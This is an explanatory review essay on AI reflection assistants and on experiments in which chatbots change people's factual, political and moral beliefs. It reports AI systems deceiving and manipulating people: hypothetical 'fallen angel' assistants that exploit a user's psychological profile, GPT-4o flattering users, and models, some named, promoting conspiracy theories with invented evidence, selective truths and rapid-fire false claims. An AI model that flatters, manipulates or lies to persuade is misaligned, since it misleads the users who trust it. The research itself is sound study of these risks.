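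Suppose Helen is choosing between two positions. In the first she keeps all her starting judgments, including that boiling crabs, fishing for sport and setting mousetraps are all acceptable, and she explains them with a theory full of exceptions. In the other she adopts one simple principle against causing needless pain and gives up half her starting judgments. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the comparison looks like this:

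| | Keep the judgments | Adopt the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Systematicity | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Faithfulness | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Score with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Score with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The principle wins with the first set of weights and loses with the second, although the facts about crabs are the same in both rows. The weights determine how much a conviction counts against a simple theory, and moral philosophers have long disagreed about that. If a theory condemns most fishing, some conclude that most fishing is wrong, while others conclude that the theory is false. Shipping a tool with one set of weights would build in one side of this disagreement, and users would see only a score to two decimal places.

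Software could still make good use of the model, because it gives a program something definite to search for. Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium offer only a metaphor of going back and forth. A program could record which judgment Helen dropped at each step and why the score went up. It could also run the search with many different weights and tell her which of her judgments survive in nearly all of them. If her view on mousetraps survives only when faithfulness has most of the weight, she learns how much she is relying on the fact that she held it at the start. But the program would need a list of sentences and the logical relations between them, so all the difficulties of translation would arise again before the search could begin.

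The model is no reason to expect people to agree. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a separate model of a community whose members use the method. Every member reached an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

### From the Dennett model to current assistants

Before chatbots became popular, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, further on the writings of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. They wanted it to write like him. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes the test. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, the researchers collected four answers from the model to each one, and 425 participants tried to pick out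 Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. People with no background in philosophy did little better, and 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51 percent of the time.

The experts did far better than chance, but still chose the machine's answer about half the time. That result was impressive for a model that is now very old, and it showed that a model could sound like Dennett. But a fluent imitation can contain an argument whose flaw he would have spotted at once. If Helen asked such a model what Dennett would have said about crabs, she might get a useful objection, but she should check it as she would an anonymous one.

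Philosophers who tried general chatbots soon afterwards were less impressed. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) reported that philosophers found the models too servile, passive and incurious to help them think. The models tended to agree and wait for the next instruction instead of taking an interest in the problem and persistently questioning weak steps, as a good colleague would. The paper proposed several roles in which a model would take more initiative.

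Reports on newer models are mixed. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) followed philosophers over several years. They became more critical of the idea that AI could really think, yet AI texts from 2025 scored higher in blind ratings than texts by human experts. These findings are compatible, since a reader can rate a text highly and still doubt that any thinking produced it. Ratings of a finished text are also little evidence of whether a model helps someone else write a better one. In the discussion of PhilLit, the philosopher Simon Goldstein said he had yet to see a good piece of philosophy that would have been significantly worse without AI, and that he wanted to see one so he could learn how to do it.

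### Saved time and lost practice

Supporters say these assistants free philosophers to do more of the thinking. Richard Chappell, a philosopher, said in the same discussion that he loves writing and arguing but not searching databases, and would gladly hand over part of the search. Himmelreich said he had been reading more since he started using a version of PhilLit, because he spent less time opening tabs. Another commenter said a quick review helps most when someone has a promising idea outside her field, because she can find out what to read before she commits a year to it. Someone on a short contract can't risk a year on an idea that might fail the way a tenured professor can.

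David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, thought the dispute depended on the purpose of philosophical research. If the purpose is to increase what humanity understands, he argued, philosophers should judge the tools by their results, as other researchers do. Nobody would tell cancer researchers to avoid a useful tool on the grounds that reading papers slowly makes them better people. In his view, refusing the tools makes sense only if the purpose of philosophy is to improve the philosopher.

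A junior professor replied that this was a false choice, because collective understanding depends on philosophers with good intellectual habits. The reply is convincing where results are hard to check. A cancer drug can be tested in patients, whoever designed the trial, but other philosophers have to judge whether an argument about crabs works. They learned to do this by reading many arguments and finding out which ones failed. If fewer of them do that, the profession gets worse at telling whether its tools are any good.

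Reading forty papers on animal pain would also teach Helen things a summary can't, such as which experiments everyone relies on, which objections specialists have stopped taking seriously, and which authors exaggerate. One commenter on the PhilLit post, who opposes using chatbots for research, published about thirty articles and three books within nine years of finishing his doctorate. He put this down mostly to writing every day, but said he could do that only because he already knew the literature well. He also asked whether Himmelreich would still be doing the old kind of searching alongside the new in a few years. He was right to ask, since people have little reason to keep practising what a tool does well for them.

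The same worry applies to objections. Comments on Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* discussed what authors should disclose. One view was that a chatbot's suggestions are like an adviser's, which nobody acknowledges line by line. A commenter named Kimberly answered that an author has to interpret an adviser's feedback and work it into the paper, while a chatbot can write out the objection and the rebuttal in full. An author who accepts both skips the work in which she would have found the weaknesses in her argument. By August 2026 the philosopher Dan Kaufman had complained, in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), that colleagues who use AI in their research excuse it as no different from a spell-checker. That excuse is weak, because spell-checkers don't supply objections.

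The assistant's usefulness probably depends largely on who uses it and when. Helen has published for years and knows what a serious objection looks like, at least in her own field. If she writes down her own objections before asking for more, she can compare the two lists and learn what she tends to miss. A first-year graduate student who asks for the list straight away can't make that comparison, and is also more likely to believe that Aunt Dahlia's first premise already contained an "ought".

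## Designs for a personal reflection assistant

Most people facing a hard decision want something like a friend who knows them and has time to talk, rather than a bibliography or fifty objections. Philosophers were designing such an assistant before chatbots could converse well, and their designs differ mainly in how much of the thinking they leave to the user.

### An adviser that applies your own principles

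*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with someone who cares about the environment but throws an empty cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where each bin's contents go. Her values are fine, but she lacks the time and information to act on them.

Their adviser would supply both. The user would tell it what matters to her, and it would gather the relevant facts, work out how well each option meets her criteria and rank the options. An app that finds cheap restaurants nearby could just as easily look for ones that serve no factory-farmed meat. Many people can't state their principles, so the adviser could also ask what they think is right in various situations, infer rules from the answers and save those rules for later. It could take other people's values into account too, for example by reminding a user who is booking dinner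 that her partner is vegetarian.

The philosopher Roderick Firth had analysed moral judgments as the reactions of an "ideal observer" who knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted software that came close to this but kept the user's own values. Its advice is therefore always conditional on the user's principles. If Ruth told it that a promise to a parent must be kept whatever happens, it would rank the ways of keeping her father in his house and put the care home last. If she told it that safety comes first, it would probably reverse the order. But Ruth is stuck because she doesn't know which of these principles she believes.

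An obvious objection is that a tool that applies your principles cannot correct them. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice will make people think again. A utilitarian, who believes in doing the most good for everyone impartially, might learn that she should give half her income to charity. She could then decide to give a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. This is a good reply when the advice feels wrong to the user. But a man who believes that wives should obey their husbands, and whose intuitions agree, would find the advice sensible and so would not be prompted to reconsider.

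For such cases, Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of moral experts build in "moral filters", such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal. They answer the question of whose ethics the experts would use by arguing that liberal societies already enforce a few basic rules on everyone, and that users could pursue very different values within those rules. Catholics could choose an adviser set up by Catholic experts, and utilitarians could choose another. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the filters would sometimes be wrong, since stealing may be right if it saves someone from starving, but they think such cases are rare.

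They also hope that the adviser will eventually move people towards more objective moral views, and perhaps even become a "persuader". In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels argue that a tool that only applies the user's values can improve her only a little, while one that pushes her towards better values leaves anyone who starts with the wrong ones to either obey the machine or carry on as before. This slightly oversimplifies the choice, because a person can also change her mind after hearing a good argument. But in that case she improves because of the argument, so she needs a tool that is good at arguing or asking questions.

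*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds the practical difficulty that people's values change and that people often don't recognise the values they hold. If Ruth set up an adviser at 40, when both her parents were healthy, it might still be applying the principles she held then when she is 56.

### An assistant that asks

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) objected that the adviser's user would learn very little. She never has to understand how her values lead to its recommendations, so if it broke down, she might decide no better than before she had it. *Rage against the authority machines* agrees, and classes even an adviser that applies the user's own values as an "authority machine", because she still defers to its reasoning.

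Lara and Deckers's assistant would test the user's proposed solution but leave the final decision to the user. If Ruth proposed keeping her father at home, partly because people decline faster in care homes, the assistant might ask for evidence of that. It might also ask what she meant by "a home" when she promised never to put him in one, and whether that included a flat with a warden downstairs. It would look for contradictions in her reasons and tell her if her conclusion was far from what most people think. If she had slept badly, it would warn her that this was a poor time to decide. Once she had decided, it would help her plan how to carry out her decision.

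Educational software had already done some of this. One program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned patient who wanted doctors to stop treating him. It regularly asked students whether doctors should let him die, then showed them interviews with Cowart, his mother, his lawyer or his doctor that might change their minds. The program could show only interviews filmed beforehand, whereas Lara and Deckers wanted an assistant that could respond to anything a user said.

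Lara and Deckers's sample questions start with "Why?" and "What makes you think that?", but they also include "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?", which is really a fairly aggressive statement. They want the assistant to change people's values by showing them the force of good arguments. They also predict that users will trust it more if its "personality" resembles their own. A matching personality would be a strange feature in a tool meant to build independent judgment, since Ruth would accept some of its points partly because it sounded like her.

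Another objection is that the assistant's choice of questions would steer Ruth, as the example of her aunt did. Lara and Deckers reply that algorithms should keep the assistant from favouring any moral theory, and that the user decides in the end. But users may not notice any steering that remains. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which examined online discussions among chatbot users, argues that reflection with AI in general can feel self-directed because nobody is pressing the user, even as the model's training and conversational cues quietly reinforce what she already believes.

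Volkman and Gabriels would give up on neutrality, pointing out that Socrates was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose several AI mentors, each trained in a tradition such as Stoicism or Buddhism, who would argue with the user and with one another. They accept that so many perspectives may make moral improvement harder, but say that making things harder is a philosopher's job. Ruth could hear from a virtual Confucius about what children owe their parents, and from a virtual Epictetus about accepting what she can't control. This is a better answer to the objection, since she would see the mentors disagree. But somebody would still choose the mentors, and she might talk only to the one she liked.

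Lara later expanded the Socratic design into a proposed voice assistant called SocrAI. According to a Nautilus interview he gave after ChatGPT had become famous, some companies had contacted him but nobody had developed it commercially. Language models have since made this kind of conversation easy to automate, and researchers have tested the AI Reflector, which asks questions of people preparing for group discussions.

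### A coach that keeps notes

Forethought's 2026 designs add a memory of the user. With her permission, the reflection scaffolding would draw on her journals, voice notes and calendar, and optionally on video of her reactions to a topic. It would use these to build and keep revising a "psychological map" of facts and guesses about her. Ruth's map might include the guess that she agrees to whatever her family asks and resents it afterwards.

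She and the coach would first agree on what kind of support she wanted. It would then mostly listen, without showing her its thinking, and push back when it guessed that this would help. It would also separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want. It could help her design an experiment, such as a week's trial stay for her father, and check in with her afterwards. Another component would watch for signs of a mental health crisis and refer her to expert help.

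Forethought thinks it shouldn't be hard to build a moderately useful reflection assistant, because many people already use chatbots in roughly this way. The challenge is making it reliable. One suggestion is to record how professionals would handle each step and train a model on those records.

### A program that interrupts

Ruth has to open the coach, but a guardian angel would run all the time. Suppose she drafts a message to her brother at 11:40 one night: "You have never once picked him up off a floor, so keep your opinions to yourself." The program would analyze the draft along with who it is for, what the two have written before and how busy her week has been. Some detectors would check for ethical, legal, financial, privacy and personal risks. Others would check for a "hot state", such as tiredness or hurry, in which people decide badly.

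The program would then choose how strongly to intervene. It could do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning with its reasons. It could also, optionally, alert a trusted person. Ruth could ask it to rewrite the message, hold it until morning or get someone else to read it first.

Forethought thinks no part of this is obviously out of reach, but expects it to be a major software project that might be expensive to run. It suggests starting with a plugin that catches heated emails. The plugin would have to be very accurate for people to tolerate it. Suppose Ruth sends 500 messages a month and would regret one of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of regrettable messages and wrongly flags only 2 percent of harmless ones would give her about ten false alarms a month and at most one useful warning. She would probably switch it off. Graded interventions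 reduce the problem, because a small cue is easier to ignore than a pop-up.

Forethought wants the guardian angel to help users in ways they later endorse, which developers can learn only by asking them afterwards. Its related design for social media feeds would ask people to rate what they saw a few days earlier and occasionally interview them at more length. Forethought admits that people may misjudge what was good for them, and that developers may need a lot of this data before they can build a product good enough to attract the users who would supply it. Ruth can say the next morning whether she is glad she held back an email, but she might need a year to judge her decision about moving her father, and she would never see how the other choice turned out.

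### Fallen angels

Forethought warns of closely related tools, "something like 'fallen angels'", that constrain or manipulate people's choices. Turning a reflection assistant into one would require very little change to the software. Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant started training it to maximise the time she spends with it. The assistant could then use the map that helped the coach ask about her guilt to choose the message that will bring her back at midnight. It could learn to end each round of questioning by raising a new doubt. If a chain of care homes paid for referrals, the assistant could use the detector that found she was too tired to write to her brother to show her an advertisement at that same moment.

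Ruth would find this hard to notice, because the questions could sound just as kind as before. Even training the program on her later endorsement can go wrong. If it is scored on the ratings she gives a week later, it could raise them by helping her decide well, but reassuring her all week that she had decided well would probably be easier.

### Scoring four personas

The same language model can have very different manners depending on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) compared four personas created this way. The Socratic persona asked probing questions and refused to give direct answers. The Guardian Angel, unrelated to Forethought's program, offered warmth and reassurance. The Rational Counselor weighed costs, benefits and principles. The Virtue Exemplar had instructions to combine the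 other three approaches as the situation required.

Wu and colleagues gave each of the four personas to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and presented six dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud at work. In three scripted turns, the "user" described the dilemma, resisted with a line such as "I just feel too terrible to decide", and asked what the model would choose in her place. Wu and colleagues call the resulting 360 replies independent observations, but they come from only 120 conversations.

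Human coders rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for the user's autonomy, help with reasoning, recognition of emotion, neutrality about values, constructive challenge and rapport. The lead researcher and a student who didn't know the hypotheses both coded about 20 percent, and the researcher coded the rest alone. The transcripts had no labels, but a coder could easily recognise a persona that answers everything with a question.

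| Persona | Average rating | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.95 | 4.60 |
| Guardian Angel | 5.92 | 4.86 |
| Virtue Exemplar | 5.64 | 5.36 |
| Rational Counselor | 4.02 | 3.13 |

The Socratic persona had the highest average across the six qualities, but the Virtue Exemplar came first because the final score subtracts the standard deviation from that average. This favours a persona that is fairly good at everything, as the Virtue Exemplar was instructed to be. The scale also gives top marks for neutrality to a model that declines to share an opinion even when asked, so a model that answered the third question frankly would lose points.

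These results aren't evidence about users' judgment, because there were no users. Wu and colleagues conclude that the Socratic persona was better at eliciting reflection in existential dilemmas, but it was responding to a script, which can't reflect. The script also couldn't answer questions, so the persona couldn't build each question on the last answer, as it is meant to do.

### Instructions that a model ignored

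*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, or by answering nearly identical questions in a plain online form. In the larger of its two studies, which used a national sample, people who talked to the model ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than those who used the form. More doubt may be healthy if the plan was poor, but the program was meant to help people explore careers and commit to one, and the form cost almost nothing to run.

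The model in that study had instructions similar to a reflection coach's, which were to keep replies short, not validate everything automatically, and ask "gently challenging" questions. Nepal and colleagues labeled all 17,930 turns from both studies using AI models they had checked against human coders. GPT-4o generally kept its replies short, but it praised participants in about half of its turns and almost never challenged them. Newer models may do better, but a designer can't assume that a coach will challenge users just because it is prompted to.

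The praise had no measurable link to how people fared, but pressure to decide did. The form asked for each decision once, while the model tended to ask again when someone hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended the program with the most doubt. This doesn't prove that the pressure caused the doubt, since doubtful people hesitate more and so get asked more often. Still, the model's repeated questions may have influenced people even though it didn't argue for anything. Nepal and colleagues recommend limiting how often an assistant demands a decision and letting users decline. Both would be easy to add to Forethought's coach and to check in its transcripts.

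### Paternalism, privacy and reluctant users

Forethought expects some people to find guardian angels paternalistic, and suggests presenting them as a way of "catching silly mistakes" instead of "enhancing human judgement". This is marketing advice. A better reply comes from the design, since the user chooses to install the program and can ignore its warnings. The objection is still strong in some cases. Ruth's angry email might be the first honest thing she has told her brother in years, and a calmer version might let him go on doing nothing. Offering to hold the message until morning seems acceptable, because she can still send it as it is. Alerting another person is much harder to defend unless she chose that person and agreed to the alerts beforehand.

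Forethought proposes encrypting the psychological map, storing it on the user's device, and keeping other data there where possible. But it also expects builders to use the leading models, which mostly run in companies' data centres. Many of Ruth's drafts would therefore probably have to leave her device, along with messages from her brother, who never agreed to this.

The older designs would have collected even more intimate data. Giubilini and Savulescu imagined sensors in clothing, and contact lenses that measure blood sugar, so that a hungry person could put off an argument. Lara and Deckers wanted to monitor hormones and sleep. *AI as IA* (2025) notes that a moral adviser doesn't inherently need to monitor anyone's brain states, although these proposals involve it. Designers could remove the sensors with little loss, but removing the memory would be a greater loss, because a coach that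 knows nothing about Ruth can ask her only generic questions.

A reflection coach, like the Cosmos tools that withhold answers, may not attract the people who need it most. Forethought points out that people have to be open to change before they will examine themselves, and worries especially about decision-makers in governments and AI companies. It proposes thinking carefully about how to present the tools, and starting with people who already feel the need and organisations that want to avoid expensive mistakes, perhaps in finance or law.

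Selling guardian angels to organisations would reach people who would never install one themselves, but it would also let the employer choose the program's objective. Suppose an engineer writes to a regulator late at night about a fault her company has hidden. A guardian angel on the company's email system would detect that the message poses legal and reputational risks and that she is tired. It might suggest that she wait until morning and ask her manager to read the message first.

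## Dialogues that change factual beliefs

Most designs for a personal assistant leave the conclusion to the user. In the largest experiments on AI conversation, researchers choose the conclusion beforehand and instruct a model to argue for it, which makes the model a directive assistant. Many of these experiments ask about matters of fact, such as whether aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behaviour. Unlike Ruth's question, this one has a known answer, so researchers can tell whether a conversation moved someone towards the truth.

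### The 2024 experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans in paid online surveys to name a conspiracy theory they found convincing and describe the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading OpenAI model at the time, condensed each answer into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50.

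About 60 percent of the participants then discussed their theory with the model. It had their reasons and rating, and was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was unsupported. Someone who thought the 9/11 attacks were an inside job because of the way one building fell could therefore get a reply about that building. The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The other 40 percent talked to the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. This control group showed how much ratings change when people chat with an AI and answer the same question twice.

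In the first experiment, with 774 people, those who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their starting confidence, and their belief fell by 16.8 points more than the control group's. In a second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation) were 1.15 and 0.79, where 0.5 usually counts as medium. Excluding everyone who scored below 50 probably inflates these effect sizes, because it narrows the spread of scores and so reduces the standard deviation.

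Costello and colleagues contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. Even if the 14 percent who didn't reply had fully returned to their old beliefs, a difference of 12.7 points would have remained. This is remarkable for an eight-minute conversation, though few people gave up their theory completely. Just over a quarter of those who discussed it ended below the midpoint of 50, so nearly three-quarters still leaned towards believing it or were undecided.

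A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. That is reassuring about well-known theories, which people have been refuting for years, but models do worse on recent news. In a later experiment, run days after the American activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025, the model wrongly told 34 participants that he hadn't been murdered, probably because its training data ended before the murder.

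In 2026 *Science*, which published the 2024 figures, alerted readers to problems in the data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers' code did not exclude participants by the rules the paper described, and that a programming error added spliced rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released on 29 September 2026 cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show a fall in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The exact numbers may change a little, but the main finding looks safe. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments.

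### Evidence, tone and the source

The conversations might have worked because the model had good evidence, because it had a pleasant manner, or because people trusted it, thinking a machine has no side. *Just the facts* tested variations of the conversation on 1,297 people in eight groups, and the effect persisted in most of them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) summarizes experiments of this kind as suggesting that relevant facts and evidence are the key ingredient.

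The dialogues seem to work even when people don't believe they are talking to a neutral machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 955 people. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and the experiment also varied whether the model wrote in a more human way. Rand's slides report no significant differences, and strong statistical evidence that there were none. But people have reason to trust an expert too, and the experiment didn't test what would happen if the same facts seemed to come from a stranger or a political opponent. The 2024 conversations did work better on people who already trusted AI.

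Reading a list of facts reduces conspiracy beliefs much less than a conversation with an AI does. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran experiments in the days after two American shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the murder of Charlie Kirk. They studied people who held conspiracy beliefs about the shootings, 472 for the first and 1,042 for the second. Half discussed their belief with a Google model, a quarter read 15 facts about the event, with sources, and the rest debated cats and dogs. The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points more than the debate about pets did, and the list of facts by about 1 point more. A conversation can address a person's own reasons for a belief, which a list can't, and it also holds people's attention for longer. This comparison can't show which of these explains the difference.

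The Trump experiment complicates the case that evidence is what changes people's minds, because hardly anyone knew anything about the gunman at the time. The model used fewer facts and arguments than in conversations about older theories, and more often pointed out how little was known, asked what evidence would change the person's mind, or recommended reliable sources. There was still an effect, roughly half the size of the one found in 2024. Costello, Rabb and colleagues suggest that week-old beliefs may not have hardened yet. They didn't control which tactics the model used, so it isn't known which ones worked. A tool that asks questions might achieve some of this effect without supplying any evidence. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) cites work by Meyer and colleagues in which models lowered conspiracy beliefs just by getting people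 to reflect on how uncertain those beliefs were.

### Arguing for the false side

The 2024 participants moved towards the truth because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talk to a model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The researchers allowed the model to lie in all but one of the experiments.

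| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

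In arguing for epistemic tools, Finnveden took some encouragement from an older test in which models were better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. These experiments found no consistent advantage for truth when the model was free to lie. Standard GPT-4o almost never refused to promote a conspiracy theory, and on average it moved people about as far toward belief as away from it. In the first experiment, though, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

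Participants couldn't tell from the conversation that the model was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against it and said they had learned more from the arguments for it. They also found the model that misled them more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. Training an assistant on ratings like these could lead it to mislead people.

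Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less successful at promoting conspiracy theories but did not significantly change its success at refuting them. This was partly because, in about 15 percent of conversations, it no longer argued for the theory and often argued against it instead. In the remaining conversations it still raised belief in the theory, mostly with true statements. Psychologists call misleading someone by choosing which truths to tell "paltering", and checking each statement for accuracy would not detect it. For example, an assistant that earned commission from care homes could tell Ruth, accurately, how dangerous falls are at her father's age without mentioning how residents fare after they move in.

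The table omits GPT-5.2, another model from the same period, because it mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. It argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this use, though the other three companies evidently hadn't. Those companies have since released newer models, and users can't know how these behave until somebody tests them.

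Corrections worked well. After the misleading conversations in the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began with 49 percent confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o argued for the claim with invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after the correction. It's good that the damage was reversible, but someone whose confidence changes this much in one sitting seems to be accepting whichever argument they heard most recently. Outside an experiment, there may well be no correction after the misleading conversation.

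Participants changed their private beliefs about equally whether the chatbot argued for or against a theory, but they were more careful about what they would say in public. Arguments against a theory cut the share willing to post in favour of it by about 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by 9 points at most. Social media posts may therefore understate how much a misleading chatbot has changed people's minds.

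Nobody tells ordinary chatbots which side to argue on most questions, but they are still biased. In an interview carried by To Vima, Rand said most evaluations he had seen found their information pretty good, but they are also designed to produce answers people like. He was unsure how far they would correct a false belief and how far they would flatter the person who holds it.

### Political persuasion

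The factual claims people use to support political opinions can be checked, unlike the opinions themselves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 80,000 people, who discussed subjects such as health funding or immigration for about ten minutes. According to Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column, *AI bots have become frighteningly good at political propaganda*, a 200-word statement written by AI wasn't very persuasive, but conversations were, and people's opinions were still changed a month later.

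Models became more persuasive but less accurate when the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and information. With this instruction, they made about 25 claims per conversation, and the accuracy of one GPT-4 model fell from 78 to 62 percent. At that accuracy, nine or ten of the 25 claims would be wrong. A listener who wanted to check them all during the conversation would have 24 seconds for each. Olson compares this to the "Gish gallop", a debating trick named after the creationist Duane Gish, in which a speaker makes claims faster than anyone can answer them.

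Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reported that AI had overtaken human experts at changing people's minds. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude from several studies that AI persuades mainly by supplying a large amount of relevant evidence. If so, text gives AI an advantage, because a person has to type every fact and can't use their face and voice as a doorstep canvasser can. Still, a great deal of political argument now takes place in text.

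The conspiracy experiments suggest that persuasion comes at the expense of accuracy only in some cases. When GPT-4o had to be truthful, it lost hardly any of its power to refute conspiracy theories, presumably because there were plenty of true things to say, but it lost most of its power to promote them. Among the 2026 models in the table, Claude told far fewer falsehoods than Gemini when promoting a theory but raised belief by more, though the two models differ in too many other ways for this to show much about whether lying makes a model more convincing. Plausibly, people respond to the number of relevant-sounding claims, and a model under pressure to produce more of them runs out of true ones. It would run out sooner on the side with less evidence, but a developer who rewarded only persuasion would have no reason to stop it from going on to make false claims on either side.

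The researchers paid participants in all these experiments. A campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and anyone using a chatbot to refute conspiracy theories would have to get believers to talk to it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand thought it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to do so.

### The next question

Talking to a model may rid someone of a false belief without making them better at forming beliefs. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* that in these conversations the AI largely supplies the reasoning and evidence, which people then evaluate. A participant who stops believing in chemtrails could still be just as easily taken in by a new conspiracy theory.

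Participants in the first 2024 experiment were also asked about 15 conspiracy theories, most of which any one participant hadn't discussed. Average belief in them fell by about 3 points and was still about 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. The change was small, but it is some evidence that the conversations also affected belief in theories they didn't cover.

The Trump experiment allowed a more natural test when police found another gunman, on Trump's property, two months after the first shooting. Costello, Rabb and colleagues surveyed 270 of the original believers about the new incident. Those who had discussed their theory with the model had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people. This analysis wasn't preregistered, and when the researchers preregistered a similar test after the Kirk experiment, the effect mostly disappeared. They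 asked 872 returning participants about an attack on a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation had made no significant difference. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but that difference shrank and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had come back.

Even a clear result would not have shown why participants doubted the next conspiracy theory. They might have learned to ask what the evidence was, or they might have become more willing to accept official accounts of anything. Either habit would lead them to reject false theories, so researchers can distinguish the two only by also asking about real conspiracies. About 1 percent of the 2024 participants chose a real one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments in mind control. The model didn't significantly lower their belief, but there were so few of them that the estimate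 ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

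## Dialogues that change moral judgments

Researchers can check a conspiracy theory against evidence, but they have no established answer for moral questions such as how wrong it is for a manager to promote a relative. They can measure how far a conversation moved someone's judgment, but not whether the judgment improved, so what matters is how the person came to change it. Experiments on moral judgment are also mostly smaller than those on factual beliefs, and many use artificial cases.

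### Eight conversations in Hong Kong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight fairly minor wrongs, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same scenario again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and had secret instructions to change the rating. In the other four, a second chatbot discussed something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios once more.

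The chatbot tried to make participants more lenient if their first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

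These averages come from the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions. Among all 47 who returned, ratings on the leniency side fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

Teng and colleagues report large effect sizes for the immediate changes, 0.74 for leniency and 1.58 for strictness, but the usual formula for Cohen's d gives about 0.45 and 0.95. Teng and colleagues also say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings didn't change significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up in either direction.

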